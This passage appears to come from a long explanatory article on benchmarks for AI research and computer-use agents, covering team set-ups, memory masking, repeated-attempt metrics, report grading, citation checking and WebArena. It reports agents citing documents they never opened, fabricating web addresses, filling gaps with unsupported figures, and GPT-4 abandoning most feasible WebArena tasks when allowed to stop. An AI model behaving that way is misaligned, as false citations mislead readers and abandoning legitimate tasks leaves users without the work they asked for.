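| Claude Mythos 5 | One agent | 10 million | 88.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Team of ten | 1 million per agent | 92.2% |
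| Claude Mythos 5 | Lead agent with subagents | 1 million per agent, no cap on subagents | 93.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | One agent | Not listed | 84.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Several agents | Not listed | 88.5% |

The ten agents in the team are equals who all see the question and can message each other. One of them submits the answer. In the best-scoring set-up, a lead agent creates subagents and gives each its own instructions. The subagents don't see the original question. They work in the background while the lead continues searching, and they keep their memory between assignments.

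In the best-scoring set-up, a team of Mythos 5 copies made about 44% fewer errors than a single copy. For Opus 4.8 the reduction was about 27%, which brought the team's score to 88.5%, level with the 88.0% of a single Mythos 5. These similar scores don't show that the two models are equally good, because Opus 4.8, the weaker model, was run in a more expensive way.

The reason teams do better is less clear. The team of ten and the single agent had the same combined limit of 10 million tokens, so the gain doesn't come simply from a higher limit. But Anthropic found that actual token use rose with the number of agents, and the set-up with subagents had no overall limit. For Opus 4.8, without the token limits, there is no way to separate the effect of better organisation from that of extra token use.

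Anthropic compared its teams of agents with a single agent, but a team also gets several tries at the same question. If ten agents search independently and the group keeps the most convincing answer, accuracy could rise without any cooperation. A fairer test of teamwork would compare the team with ten independent agents, using the same total number of tokens and a rule for choosing among the independent agents' answers.

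Teams were also faster, mostly on hard questions. Anthropic measured difficulty by the average success rate of earlier Claude models. On questions that those models got right at least half the time, the median speed-up from ten agents was 0.8, meaning the team was slower, because coordination took more time than it saved. On harder questions, the median speed-up was 1.6, and the total time fell by a factor of 4.4. These figures are estimates based on token counts, fixed processing speeds and the measured time of each tool call, so they leave out delays from busy servers.

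### What an agent should forget

A single agent with a 10-million-token limit can't keep everything it reads in context, since the model's context window holds 1 million tokens. Each time the context reached 200,000 tokens, Anthropic's harness therefore replaced the earlier part with a summary, a method called compaction. Masking, a simpler method, hides old search results and pages but keeps the agent's reasoning and its list of actions.

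Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents*, tested when this helps. Their harness kept the results of roughly the last five steps and replaced older ones with a short placeholder that recorded which tool the agent had used and how. Error messages always stayed visible so that the agent could learn from failed commands, and the agent could reopen hidden pages. The team ran open-weight models of 4 billion to 284 billion parameters on BrowseComp-Plus with three retrievers: BM25, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and AgentIR, which is designed for search agents.

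| Model | Retriever | Everything visible | Old results hidden | Change in points | Extra tool calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | BM25 | 23.6% | 29.9% | +6.3 | 49 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | AgentIR | 62.9% | 74.6% | +11.7 | 54 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | AgentIR | 72.5% | 76.2% | +3.7 | 21 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | AgentIR | 79.4% | 79.5% | +0.1 | 69 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Max | AgentIR | 80.5% | 84.3% | +3.8 | 58 |
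| Tongyi-DeepResearch | AgentIR | 80.7% | 79.6% | −1.1 | 48 |

Zhang and colleagues divide the results into three cases. With a weak retriever, masking helps only a little, because the context contains little useful evidence. It helps most when a good retriever has found the right pages but the model has trouble picking them out. Once a model is good at ignoring irrelevant pages, masking helps little and can remove something the model would have used.

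Their measurements of the models' attention support this account. Old results make up most of the context, but at each new step the models gave about 54% of their attention to their own earlier reasoning and 26% to tool results, mainly the latest ones. The agents also rarely reopened pages from the middle of a search. Masking therefore mostly hides text the model has stopped using, which leaves room for more searching.

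Qwen3.5-35B made 54 more tool calls per question with masking, so some of its gain may come from searching longer rather than from a cleaner memory. When masking worked, it corrected about three wrong answers for every right answer it spoiled. For GPT-OSS-120B the ratio was about one to one, and the agent gained only 0.1 points while making 69 more calls per question.

The evidence that masking helps mid-range models is stronger than the evidence that it harms strong ones. Tongyi-DeepResearch lost 1.1 points, or about nine questions out of 830, which could easily be chance. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Max gained 3.8 points from almost the same starting score. The largest loss was 4.8 points, for GPT-OSS-120B on GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general assistants. The percentages imply that this was five questions out of 103. The study also left out the leading commercial models, so its pattern may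 not hold for them.

The harness mattered even without masking. Zhang and colleagues gave agents separate tools to search, to open a page at a chosen line and to find a phrase within it. With these tools and no masking, three models scored 11 to 13 points above the best published results for the same model and retriever. With AgentIR and masking added, the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS reached 73.3%, slightly above the 70.1% that GPT-5 had scored a year earlier with Qwen3-Embedding-8B. The two tests used different judges, but a reader who knew only the models' names would not expect such close scores.

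### Repeated attempts

An agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so a score also depends on how many attempts count and how the evaluator combines them. Two common measures are:

- pass@*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds.
- pass^*k*, the probability that all *k* attempts succeed.

If an agent succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, then

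pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ and pass^*k* = *p*ᵏ

If an agent succeeds on 70% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of three succeeds (pass@3) is 1 − 0.3³ = 97.3%, and the chance that all three succeed (pass^3) is 0.7³ = 34.3%. Depending on the metric, someone could truthfully describe the same agent as 97% successful or 34% reliable.

The right measure depends on the use. pass@*k* suits tasks where someone can easily recognise a correct result, as with the title of the Halloran novel. If nobody can tell which of the three answers is right, a 97% chance that the right one is among them is much less useful. pass@*k* also makes little sense for many computer-use tasks, since booking the right hall on a second attempt doesn't undo a wrong booking on the first. pass^*k* is more relevant to a job that an agent repeats every day without supervision.

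Attempts are rarely independent across a whole benchmark, because some tasks are much harder than others. Anthropic reported this for Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 scientific computing tasks. A given model solved two-thirds of the tasks either at least 80% of the time or at most 20% of the time. Consider an invented benchmark with a similar spread:

| Tasks | Success per attempt | Expected to succeed at least once in three | Expected to succeed all three times |
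|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95% | 50.0 | 42.9 |
| 35 | 60% | 32.8 | 7.6 |
| 15 | 10% | 4.1 | 0.0 |
| 100 in total | 70% on average | 86.8 | 50.4 |

The average is still 70%, but pass@3 falls from 97% to 87% and pass^3 rises from 34% to 50%. Any such variation between tasks brings the two measures closer. In the extreme case, where an agent always solves 70 tasks and never solves the other 30, both measures equal 70% and repeated attempts solve no additional tasks.

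Attempts at the same question can also fail for the same reason. Every attempt will miss the newspaper profile of Halloran if the search engine hasn't indexed it, and every correct answer will score zero if the reference answer is wrong. An evaluator therefore can't calculate pass@*k* and pass^*k* from the average score, and has to run each task several times to measure them.

For the same reason, repeating a test doesn't make up for having few tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 52.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science over 700 attempts, ten on each of 70 tasks. If the attempts had been independent, the standard error would be about 1.9 points. Anthropic puts it at 3.5 to 4.5 points for the models it tested, because most of the uncertainty comes from which tasks happen to be in the benchmark.

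### Costs and single runs on HAL

Most developers test their own models in their own harnesses. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), run by a team at Princeton University, tests many models in the same harnesses and reports cost alongside accuracy. Its *Online Mind2Web* table covers models from 2025 on the 300 live-web tasks that Xue and colleagues assembled. The table lists two harnesses, SeeAct and Browser-Use, and most models appear twice.

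GPT-5 scored 42.3% with SeeAct, the best result in the table, and 32.0% in its other entry, a difference of 31 tasks. A higher reasoning setting made much less difference than it did for gpt-oss on BrowseComp-Plus. No model's average score across its two entries changed by more than 1.5 points between the lower and higher settings.

Higher spending often did not raise scores. Gemini 2.0 Flash and one o3 entry both scored 29.0%, though the listed cost of the whole test was $8.83 for Gemini and $371.59 for o3. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 40.0% for $1,577, while GPT-5 did slightly better for $171. The contrast is even larger in HAL's *AssistantBench* table, which covers 33 time-consuming web tasks. There, o3 scored 38.8% for $15, while Claude Opus 4.1, at high reasoning effort, scored 13.8% for $780.

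On 5 October 2026 HAL announced that some of its reported costs and token counts were too high because its software had counted some model responses twice. The error exactly doubled the figures for the affected models, and HAL has not yet recalculated the table. The listed costs also don't include the caching discount that model providers give when an agent resends the same text, as it does at nearly every step.

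The doubling can't explain the largest cost differences. Claude Sonnet 4's listed cost is 9.2 times GPT-5's. The true ratio is 4.6 if only Sonnet's figure is doubled, and 18.4 if only GPT-5's is. But correcting the costs could reverse the order of o3's better entry, at $259, and Sonnet's cheaper one, at $246. Until HAL recalculates, a cost difference of less than a factor of two in this table doesn't show which agent was cheaper.

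Every entry in both tables comes from a single run, so the tables don't show how consistent the agents are. GPT-5's lead of seven tasks over Claude Sonnet 4 could disappear if someone ran the test again. HAL has stopped adding models to the leaderboard while its team works on measuring reliability.

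## How are research reports graded, and where do research agents go wrong?

One of the 100 research tasks in DeepResearch Bench is to find evidence for or against the idea that an airport with 500,000 passengers a year has measurable social and economic effects on its region. A good report could conclude that it does, or that the effects depend on the region, and two good reports could rely on entirely different studies. Unlike a BrowseComp question, the task has no reference answer, and Du, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearch Bench*, consider it almost impossible to write one.

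One way to reduce the problem is to grade only a report's substantive claims and ignore the writing. *Characterizing Deep Research* (2025) does this on the grounds that any judgment of a long report is subjective. The method suits tasks with checkable results, such as finding every paper that uses a given group of datasets, but it can't distinguish a clear analysis from a disorganized list of true statements. Most evaluators therefore compare the report with a reference report, check its citations, or grade it against a list of requirements that experts wrote for the task.

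### Comparison with a reference report

Du and colleagues wanted their 100 tasks to resemble real demand. They collected 96,147 queries that people had sent to a chatbot with web search, and used a language model to pick out the 44,019 that needed real research. They divided the tasks among 22 subject areas in the same proportions as those 44,019 queries. Specialists with a doctorate or long professional experience wrote the tasks, half in English and half in Chinese.

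Their method for grading the reports, RACE, uses Gemini 2.5 Pro as an LLM judge:

1. The judge reads the task and decides how much weight to give to comprehensiveness, depth, instruction-following and readability. It does this several times, and RACE uses the average.
2. The judge writes detailed criteria for each of these qualities, specific to the task, and gives each criterion its own weight.
3. The judge reads the agent's report next to a reference report on the same task and scores both on every criterion.
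4. Each report's weighted scores add up to a total, *S*, and the agent's final score is its share of the two totals combined:

score = *S*(agent) / (*S*(agent) + *S*(reference))

A score of 0.5 means the judge rated the two reports equally. If the agent's report gets 7.2 and the reference gets 8.0, the score is 7.2 / (7.2 + 8.0) = 0.474. On a scale of 100, a report marked 10% lower than the reference therefore scores less than 3 points below one that matches it. A report with half the reference's marks scores 33.

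Google's Gemini Deep Research scored 48.9, OpenAI's deep research 47.0, Perplexity's agent 42.3 and Grok Deeper Search 40.2. The formula makes the agents look closer than they are. A score of 47.0 corresponds to almost nine-tenths of the reference report's marks, and 40.2 to about two-thirds.

RACE needs a reference report because a judge that reads one report alone tends to give everything a high mark. To test the method, Du and colleagues had three experts score four agents' reports on each of the 50 Chinese tasks. Given two reports, RACE and the experts preferred the same one 71.3% of the time. Agreement fell to 66.6% without the reference report, but only to 71.1% without the elaborate weights. The experts agreed with one another only 68.4% of the time, so much of RACE's disagreement with them probably reflects differences of taste.

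A bigger concern is that the reference reports came from the April 2025 version of Gemini Deep Research, and the judge is also a Gemini model. Gemini's score of 48.9 is close to what any agent would get if its own reports were used as the reference. Its 1.9-point lead over OpenAI could partly reflect the judge's bias toward a familiar style.

Newer agents have passed the reference level. *AgentDisCo* (2026) reports a score of 51.4 for a system that also runs on Gemini 2.5 Pro. This score means the judge slightly preferred the new report to a machine-written one from 2025, a much weaker result than satisfying an expert.

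### Checking the citations

Du and colleagues check citations separately, with a method called FACT. A language model extracts each cited statement and its source's web address, and merges statements that repeat the same fact from the same page. Software then downloads the text of each page, and the model decides whether that text supports the statement. Citation accuracy is the share of these statements that the cited pages support.

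| Agent (2025) | RACE score | Citation accuracy | Supported citations per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 48.9 | 81.4% | 111.2 |
| OpenAI deep research | 47.0 | 78.0% | 40.8 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 42.3 | 90.2% | 31.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 40.7 | 93.7% | 32.5 |
| Grok Deeper Search | 40.2 | 83.6% | 8.2 |

The two agents with the highest RACE scores had the lowest citation accuracy in this table. Based on these averages, a Gemini report contained about 137 cited statements, about 25 of which lacked support, while a Perplexity report contained about 35, of which 3 or 4 lacked support. Someone who needs broad coverage might still prefer Gemini's report, but would have more citations to check.

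FACT ignores statements that have no citation, so an agent can score 100% by citing one safe fact and leaving fifty others without a source. This gap matters because *DREAM* (2026) found that two open-source research agents, Smolagents Open Deep Research and Tongyi Deep Research, rarely tied a claim to a particular source. As a result, they scored 4.78 and 1.03 on its citation measure. One of them ran on Claude Opus 4.6, so a capable model is not enough to produce a well-cited report.

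FACT results are also hard to reproduce. *AgentDisCo* leaves FACT out of its evaluation because many cited pages disappear over time, and citations that were sound when written then count against the agent.

### Citation errors in 2026

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on research questions from DeepResearch Bench and BrowseComp. They checked whether each link worked, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the statement that cited it. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the cited statements. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest on this last measure at 76.8%, compared with 48.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 47.7% for GPT-5.4 and 38.9% for GPT-5 Mini.

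This kind of error is hard to spot because a reader who clicks the link and finds a page on the right subject may well assume that the figure is somewhere on it.

The team also changed the maximum number of tool calls for two models. The table shows the share of cited statements that the sources supported.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
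| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, meaning that a model with more sources in context more easily attaches a fact to the wrong one. That is plausible, but their scoring rule could have produced part of the effect. Their software applies a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it. If a four-sentence paragraph ends with its only link, and the linked page supports only the last sentence, the agent gets one right out of four. An agent that has read more may write longer passages between links, which would lower its score even if it matched facts to sources equally well.

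The same rule makes it unsafe to compare these results with the 78% to 94% that most agents in the FACT table achieved a year earlier. The judge also counted uncertain cases as unsupported, and people reviewed only 50 to 100 of its decisions. The lower figures therefore don't show that citations got worse, but they suggest that readers should not take a working link as evidence for a claim.

Some links don't work because the model made them up. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that 3% to 13% of web addresses were fabricated. This is the easier of the two problems to fix, since a program can test every address before the user sees the report.

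When a research agent is made up of several agents, a source can be lost or a fact distorted each time the lead agent, or orchestrator, hands over work or receives it. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced errors in the final reports of one such system, AI-Q, to the agent that introduced them. The orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors, so most arose when it put the material together. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations. The rest were citation mistakes, such as a missing or insufficient source, and these made up over half of all errors. Two simple changes raised citation recall, the share of claims that have adequate citations, by 5%.

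### Grading with an expert's checklist

A rubric is a list of requirements that a good report should meet. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), by the company Scale AI and several universities, describes more than 2,500 of these requirements, which took over 2,800 hours of human work. Google's and OpenAI's research agents met fewer than 68% of them on average, mostly because they missed things that the request implied but did not state, and reasoned poorly about what they had found.

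Rubrics usually have weights, because some requirements matter more than others. Suppose a user wants a report comparing London concert halls that seat 150 people and cost under £90 an hour, with a recommendation. An expert writes five requirements:

| Requirement | Weight | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends a hall that meets both conditions | 1.0 | Met | Not met |
| Gives the hourly price of every hall it compares | 0.8 | Met | Met |
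| States whether each hall has wheelchair access | 0.6 | Not met | Met |
| Cites each hall's own website for its price | 0.4 | Not met | Met |
| Presents the halls in a table | 0.2 | Not met | Met |

The score is the total weight of the requirements that the report meets, divided by the total weight of all of them:

score = Σ *wᵢyᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*

where *wᵢ* is the weight of requirement *i*, and *yᵢ* is 1 if the report meets it and 0 if not. Report A scores 1.8 / 3.0 = 60%, and Report B scores 2.0 / 3.0 = 67%. Without weights the gap would be much larger, at 40% against 80%. But even with weights, the better score goes to a report that recommends a hall the user can't use. An expert could prevent this by making the recommendation worth more than everything else combined, or by capping the score of any report that fails it.

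DRACO, a benchmark of 100 tasks from real use of Perplexity's research product, scores different qualities of a report separately. According to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations*, agents did worst on citation quality and factual accuracy, where the best system reached 65% and 68%. The rubrics for medicine and law had the most penalties, because errors in those fields can do the most harm.

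### LifeSearch

*LIFESEARCH* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), from a team at the Chinese technology company Tencent, is the most recent of the large rubric benchmarks and covers everyday and professional requests. Hired crowd workers wrote the initial requests, and experts turned them into 203 tasks, 102 in Chinese and 101 in English, on subjects such as competitors, financial markets, government policy and software tools. The experts wrote 4,014 weighted requirements, about 20 per task, in more than 4,500 hours of work. About 40% of the requirements specify a number, an event or a named document, so an agent can't meet them with a vague but plausible sentence.

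Wang and colleagues ran 12 models in the same harness, with web search, page fetching and code, three times on each task.

| Model | Score | Action rounds per task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63.4% | 86.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.1% | 39.0 |
| Hy4 Preview | 49.7% | 40.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 49.2% | 22.3 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 47.5% | 25.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 46.9% | 21.1 |
| Kimi-K3 | 45.8% | 18.7 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 43.1% | 23.7 |
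| Claude Opus 4.8 | 41.9% | 12.1 |
| Hy3 | 38.9% | 31.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.1% | 11.0 |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 34.7% | 17.8 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both score about 90% on BrowseComp. Here their scores are more than 7 points apart, and both are well below the maximum. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged below 50% on 41 of the 203 tasks.

In LifeSearch, models that worked for more rounds tended to score higher. Onweller and colleagues found that more searching weakens citations, but both findings can be true because the two teams measured different things. More searching can turn up more of the 20 details that a rubric requires while making it harder to cite the right page for each one. The LifeSearch pattern also comes from comparing different models, so giving one model more rounds might not raise its score.

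Some failures came from the test's set-up. GPT-5.6 Sol and Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro sometimes asked the user a question instead of starting work, and because nobody was there to reply, the run could end without a report. In a real product, the question might have led to a better report. The agents also made mistakes of their own. Some used current data when the request specified an earlier cutoff date, and many wrote fluent summaries that left out required figures or dates.

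The judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with human experts on 84% of 402 requirements. Taking a majority vote over three runs hardly helped, because the judge made the same decision every time for 98.8% of the requirements and so repeated its mistakes. If it errs equally often on met and unmet requirements, a report that met every requirement would score about 84%, and one that met none would score about 16%. On that assumption, GPT-5.6 Sol actually met about 70% of the weighted requirements and Gemini-3.6-Flash about 28%. The errors would then narrow the gaps between agents' scores without changing their order.

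When people ranked whole reports from seven of the models on 30 tasks, their top four matched the rubric scores' top four, in the same order. But Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro ranked above Kimi-K3 on those 30 tasks and below it on all 203, so the choice of tasks can reverse a gap of 2 or 3 points.

### Tables of figures

An evaluator can avoid judging a long report by asking for a table instead. Each task in *DeepWeb-Bench* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) has eight entities, such as car makers, and eight questions about each, which gives 64 cells. The benchmark has 100 tasks, or 6,400 cells. One question requires a figure that an official document states directly, four require a calculation from several figures, and two require a projection or a "what if" estimate. The last tests what the agent does when sources disagree or no reliable source exists.

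Each cell scores 1 for a correct value with a correct derivation, 0.5 for a partly correct answer, 0.25 for a marginally relevant attempt, and 0 otherwise. If no reliable figure exists, an agent gets full marks for explaining that, half marks for giving a wide range with an estimation method, and no marks for giving a precise number.

GPT-5.5 came first of nine models with 33.4%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 31.8%. Kimi K2.6 came last with 16.8%, and the average was 27.2%. An agent whose every answer was only "marginally relevant" would score 25% on the cells that have an answer, so the models did even worse than these scores suggest. GPT-5.5 was also the grader. Its grades agreed well with people's on a sample of 200 cells, but its lead over Claude Opus 4.7 is small enough that a slight preference for its own answers could have affected the ranking.

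Two annotators sorted 500 failed cells by cause:

| Cause of failure | Top four models | Other five models |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a precise figure where the evidence supported none, or only a range | 22% | 38% |
| Chose one source without mentioning the choice | 18% | 14% |
| Had the right figures but combined them wrongly | 31% | 24% |
| Strayed from the scope of the question | 15% | 12% |
| Failed to find an available source | 14% | 12% |

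A cell about the car maker BYD shows the most common failure among the stronger models. The question was how much gross profit BYD made per vehicle. The correct method is to multiply the revenue of the car division (602 billion yuan) by its gross margin (20.2%) and divide by the number of cars delivered (4.27 million), which gives about 28,500 yuan. GPT-5.5 found all three figures, but applied the margin to the revenue of the whole company, 777 billion yuan. With these inputs the result is about 36,800 yuan, or 29% too high. (Xie and colleagues describe it as 34% too low, which doesn't fit the figures they give.)

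Xie and colleagues conclude that finding information is not the bottleneck. The annotated failures support this, but the scores are less clear. Models averaged 32.8% on questions that needed only a lookup and 26.1% on those that needed a calculation. If finding figures were easy, the lookup score should be far higher. The time and tool-call limits may explain part of the low lookup score. An agent had 30 minutes and 200 tool calls for 64 cells, or about 28 seconds and three calls per cell, and any cell it didn't reach scored zero.

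### From findings to a finished document

Office workers often need research in the form of slides or a spreadsheet, and producing these takes both deep research and computer use. In *The Hard Part Comes After Search*, Gill, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) built KNOWS, a benchmark of 110 tasks that each end in a Google document, spreadsheet or slide deck. They estimate that a typical task would take a person over two hours. One task is to prepare a lesson on the history of video games for 12- and 13-year-olds. The agent has to make a title slide with large dark-orange text, then five slides that each have points from a reliable source, a citation at the lower left and a credited image on the right, and finally a summary slide.

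Each task has about six checkpoints, which together contain about 25 smaller checks. A program tests details such as font and position, and language models judge the rest.

| Agent | Tasks fully completed | Checkpoints fully met | Individual checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Comet | 2.7% | 35.4% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.5, with screenshots | 0% | 21.8% | 46.7% |
| ChatGPT Atlas | 0% | 21.6% | 40.6% |
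| Claude Opus 4.7, with screenshots | 0% | 16.7% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, text only | 0% | 12.6% | 26.4% |

Comet completed three tasks (2.7%), all of them documents. No agent completed a spreadsheet or slide deck. Partial scores can also make an unusable result look better than it is. One of Comet's slide decks passed 59% of its checks, but the paper describes it as "a visual mess".

Comet ran on Claude Opus 4.7, which passed only 39.1% of the checks in an open-source harness. Better software probably explains much of the difference, but the test may also have favoured Comet. Before finalising the checking programs, Gill and colleagues ran them on Comet's work and corrected the problems they found. This could have fixed checks that wrongly failed Comet's typical output while leaving others that wrongly failed the other agents' output.

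Faulty checks could also push the full-completion rate towards zero. In a sample of 100 checks, the programs agreed with an expert 82% of the time. Some of the disagreements will have been cases where the programs passed incorrect work. But if even 5% of checks wrongly failed correct work, and did so independently, a flawless result would pass all 25 checks only about 28% of the time. The authors' model solutions passed every check, but the authors had debugged the programs on those solutions. The pass rate on individual checks is a safer measure. The best agent failed about a third of these checks, far more than checking errors alone are likely to explain.

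### Tool errors and errors of judgment

Yu and colleagues examined whole trajectories because a final score doesn't show where a run went wrong. They separated tool errors from errors of judgment. Tool errors include commands that the software can't read, dead pages, sites that block automated visitors, and choosing the wrong tool, such as pasting a web address into a search engine instead of opening the page.

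These error counts come from runs of MiroThinker-30B, a fairly small open model, on about 100 questions from each of four benchmarks. Two of the benchmarks, GAIA and the Chinese xbench-DeepSearch, are generally easier than BrowseComp.

| Benchmark | Steps without a tool error | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-ZH | 79% | 42% |
| BrowseComp | 75% | 17% |
| xbench-DeepSearch | 63% | 73% |
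| GAIA | 28% | 63% |

Tool errors don't necessarily lead to wrong answers, because an agent that pastes an address into the wrong tool can try again at the next step. MiroThinker made a tool error in nearly three-quarters of its steps on GAIA and still answered most questions correctly. It usually failed on BrowseComp, even though three-quarters of its steps there had no tool errors. Unreadable commands, which developers once had to work hard to prevent, were rare.

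To study errors of judgment, Yu and colleagues read a sample of runs, drew up categories and had OpenAI's GPT-5 classify the rest. They compared MiroThinker with GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of GPT-5, on 100 questions from each benchmark in the table below.

| Result of run | BrowseComp, MiroThinker | BrowseComp, GPT-5-mini | xbench, MiroThinker | xbench, GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor queries | 47 | 41 | 4 | 3 |
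| Relied on search snippets | 17 | 20 | 3 | 0 |
| Stopped too early | 4 | 20 | 1 | 75 |
| Overlooked evidence it had found | 12 | 2 | 18 | 2 |
| Stuck on an unproductive trail | 9 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| No error | 17 | 14 | 72 | 19 |
| Correct answers | 17 | 15 | 73 | 41 |

Poor queries were the most common fault of both MiroThinker and GPT-5-mini on BrowseComp. In one run, the agent had to identify a music video and searched for bands with "Saint" in their names, videos about grief and various national tragedies, without ever opening a page. On xbench-DeepSearch, MiroThinker kept searching but overlooked what it had found, while GPT-5-mini stopped too early in 75 of 100 runs.

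*From Inertia to Objectivity* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that agents may keep using poor queries because a model judges search results less critically when it wrote the query itself. The researchers collected 245 cases in which the results were clearly irrelevant and the right move was to search again. Each model saw the same results either as the outcome of its own search or as information from outside. Models were much more likely to accept the useless results when they appeared to come from their own search. The researchers then built an agent that screens results without seeing its own earlier steps, and its token costs were 33% lower than those of the agent it was based on.

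Both models in the study by Yu and colleagues are far weaker than the best current agents, so their main faults may differ from those of stronger ones. In DeepWeb-Bench, at least, the most common failures changed with the strength of the model. GPT-5 alone classified the runs, and it may classify those of a model from its own family more leniently or more harshly.

In six of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, the share of runs with no error is within 3 percentage points of accuracy. This close match is largely a result of the method, so it is weaker evidence that the error categories are valid than Yu and colleagues take it to be. GPT-5 was given the correct answer when it classified each run, and its instructions defined a successful run as one that retrieved everything needed to match that answer. A run that ended in a wrong answer would therefore rarely be classified as having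 no error, even if the search was sensible.

GPT-5-mini's result on xbench-DeepSearch is the clear exception, with 41 correct answers but only 19 clean runs. At least 22 of the correct answers, more than half, therefore came from runs that GPT-5 judged faulty. Since the usual fault was stopping early, GPT-5-mini probably often accepted a likely answer without checking every condition. In the earlier Halloran question, that would mean giving the right title after confirming only the prize and the date. Some of these answers may also have come from memory, and in other cases GPT-5 may have required more evidence than the question needed. Either way, the 41% accuracy is a poor measure of how well GPT-5-mini had verified its answers.

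### Errors in finished reports

Yu and colleagues also tested two report-writing systems on the 100 tasks of DeepResearch Bench. Open Deep Research ran on GPT-5, and Step Deep Research ran on a model called Step-3.5-Flash. They used GPT-5 to check the reports for three faults, and a report could have more than one.

| Result | Open Deep Research | Step Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| Drifted from the request | 51 | 7 |
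| Filled gaps with unsupported claims | 25 | 80 |
| Ignored conflicts between sources or relied too heavily on one | 10 | 23 |
| No error | 44 | 13 |
| RACE score | 0.536 | 0.480 |
| FACT score | 0.468 | 0.414 |

An agent drifts when it loses track of the user's conditions or format as it gathers more material. The two systems differ in both model and harness, so the study can't show whether the model or the harness led one system to drift and the other to invent.

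A report on the airport question illustrates the other two faults. The agent put the direct economic effect of one regional airport at $153 million without mentioning that a search result had shown $295 million. It also quoted two ratios, 0.0114 and 0.005 jobs per departing seat. For 500,000 seats these would give 5,700 or 2,500 jobs, but the report gave 1,560. For several precise figures, the agent cited documents it had never managed to open. A reader would have little reason to suspect any of this, because the report stayed on its subject and reached a clear conclusion.

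Open Deep Research scored above 0.5 on RACE even though GPT-5 judged that half its reports had drifted from the request. GPT-5 may have been too strict. But RACE only measures whether a report is better than the reference, which may have failed to meet some of the same conditions. Instruction-following is also just one of the four qualities that RACE combines, so a thorough and readable report can score higher than the reference without meeting the whole request.

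## How is success measured when an agent operates a website or a desktop?

A research agent produces text that someone can grade, but the only result of a computer-use agent's work may be a deleted file or a filtered list of cars on a screen. An evaluator therefore has to check what the agent did or what changed. Benchmarks run agents on saved web pages, private copies of websites or the live web, and this choice limits how evaluators can check the result.

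### Saved pages

Mind2Web, a 2023 dataset of recorded web tasks, uses saved pages that can't respond freely to clicks, so it tests agents one step at a time. Given the task, the page and the human demonstrator's earlier actions, the agent predicts the next action. As *Web Agents with World Models* (2024) explains, a step is correct only if both the element and the operation match the recording, and a task succeeds only if every step is correct. An agent with an independent 90% chance of getting each step right would complete about 48% of seven-step tasks (0.9⁷). At 50% per step, it would complete fewer than 1%.

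This method is too easy because, after a wrong prediction, the next step still starts from the demonstrator's correct actions, so the agent never has to notice a mistake and recover. It is also too harsh, because a sensible action counts as wrong if the demonstrator did something else. For example, someone shopping for pyjamas can set the price limit before or after the size, but the recording contains only one sequence. *ScribeAgent* (2024), a paper on a web agent, found that limitations in the evaluation had lowered its agent's scores. Accounting for them raised the scores for task success and element selection by an average of 8%.

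Testing on saved pages takes few resources, and every agent sees the same pages. This suits a developer who wants to compare two versions of a model quickly, but it can't show whether an agent would finish a task using steps it chose itself.

### Private copies of websites

An agent can find its own route through a working website. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) provides an online shop, a discussion forum, a code-sharing site and a system for managing a shop's content, all built with open-source software and filled with data from real sites. It also includes a map, a calculator and a copy of Wikipedia. The agent can place orders or delete reviews without affecting anyone, and the evaluator can reset every site before testing the next agent.

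The benchmark has 812 tasks made from 241 templates. Because the evaluators run the sites, a program can look up what the agent changed. One task is to post a question on the forum about whether the user needs a car in New York. The program finds the latest post and checks that its address contains "/f/nyc" (the New York section of the forum) and that its text contains "a car in NYC". The agent can reach this result by any route. The keyword test is crude, though, because it would accept "Who wants to buy a car in NYC?" and reject "Do I need a car in New York?"

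For tasks that end in an answer, the program compares the agent's text with a reference. Some answers must match exactly and others need only contain certain words. When the wording can vary, as with "2h58min" and "2:58", GPT-4 decides whether the two mean the same thing.

The best GPT-4 agent completed 14.41% of WebArena's tasks in 2023, while five computer science graduate students completed 78.24% of a sample of 170. Some of the tasks are impossible, such as finding a phone number that the shop doesn't publish, and the instructions at first told the agent to stop if it believed a task couldn't be done. GPT-4 then gave up on 54.9% of the feasible tasks. Removing this instruction raised its overall score from 11.70% to 14.41%, but reduced the share of impossible tasks it recognised from 78% to 44%.

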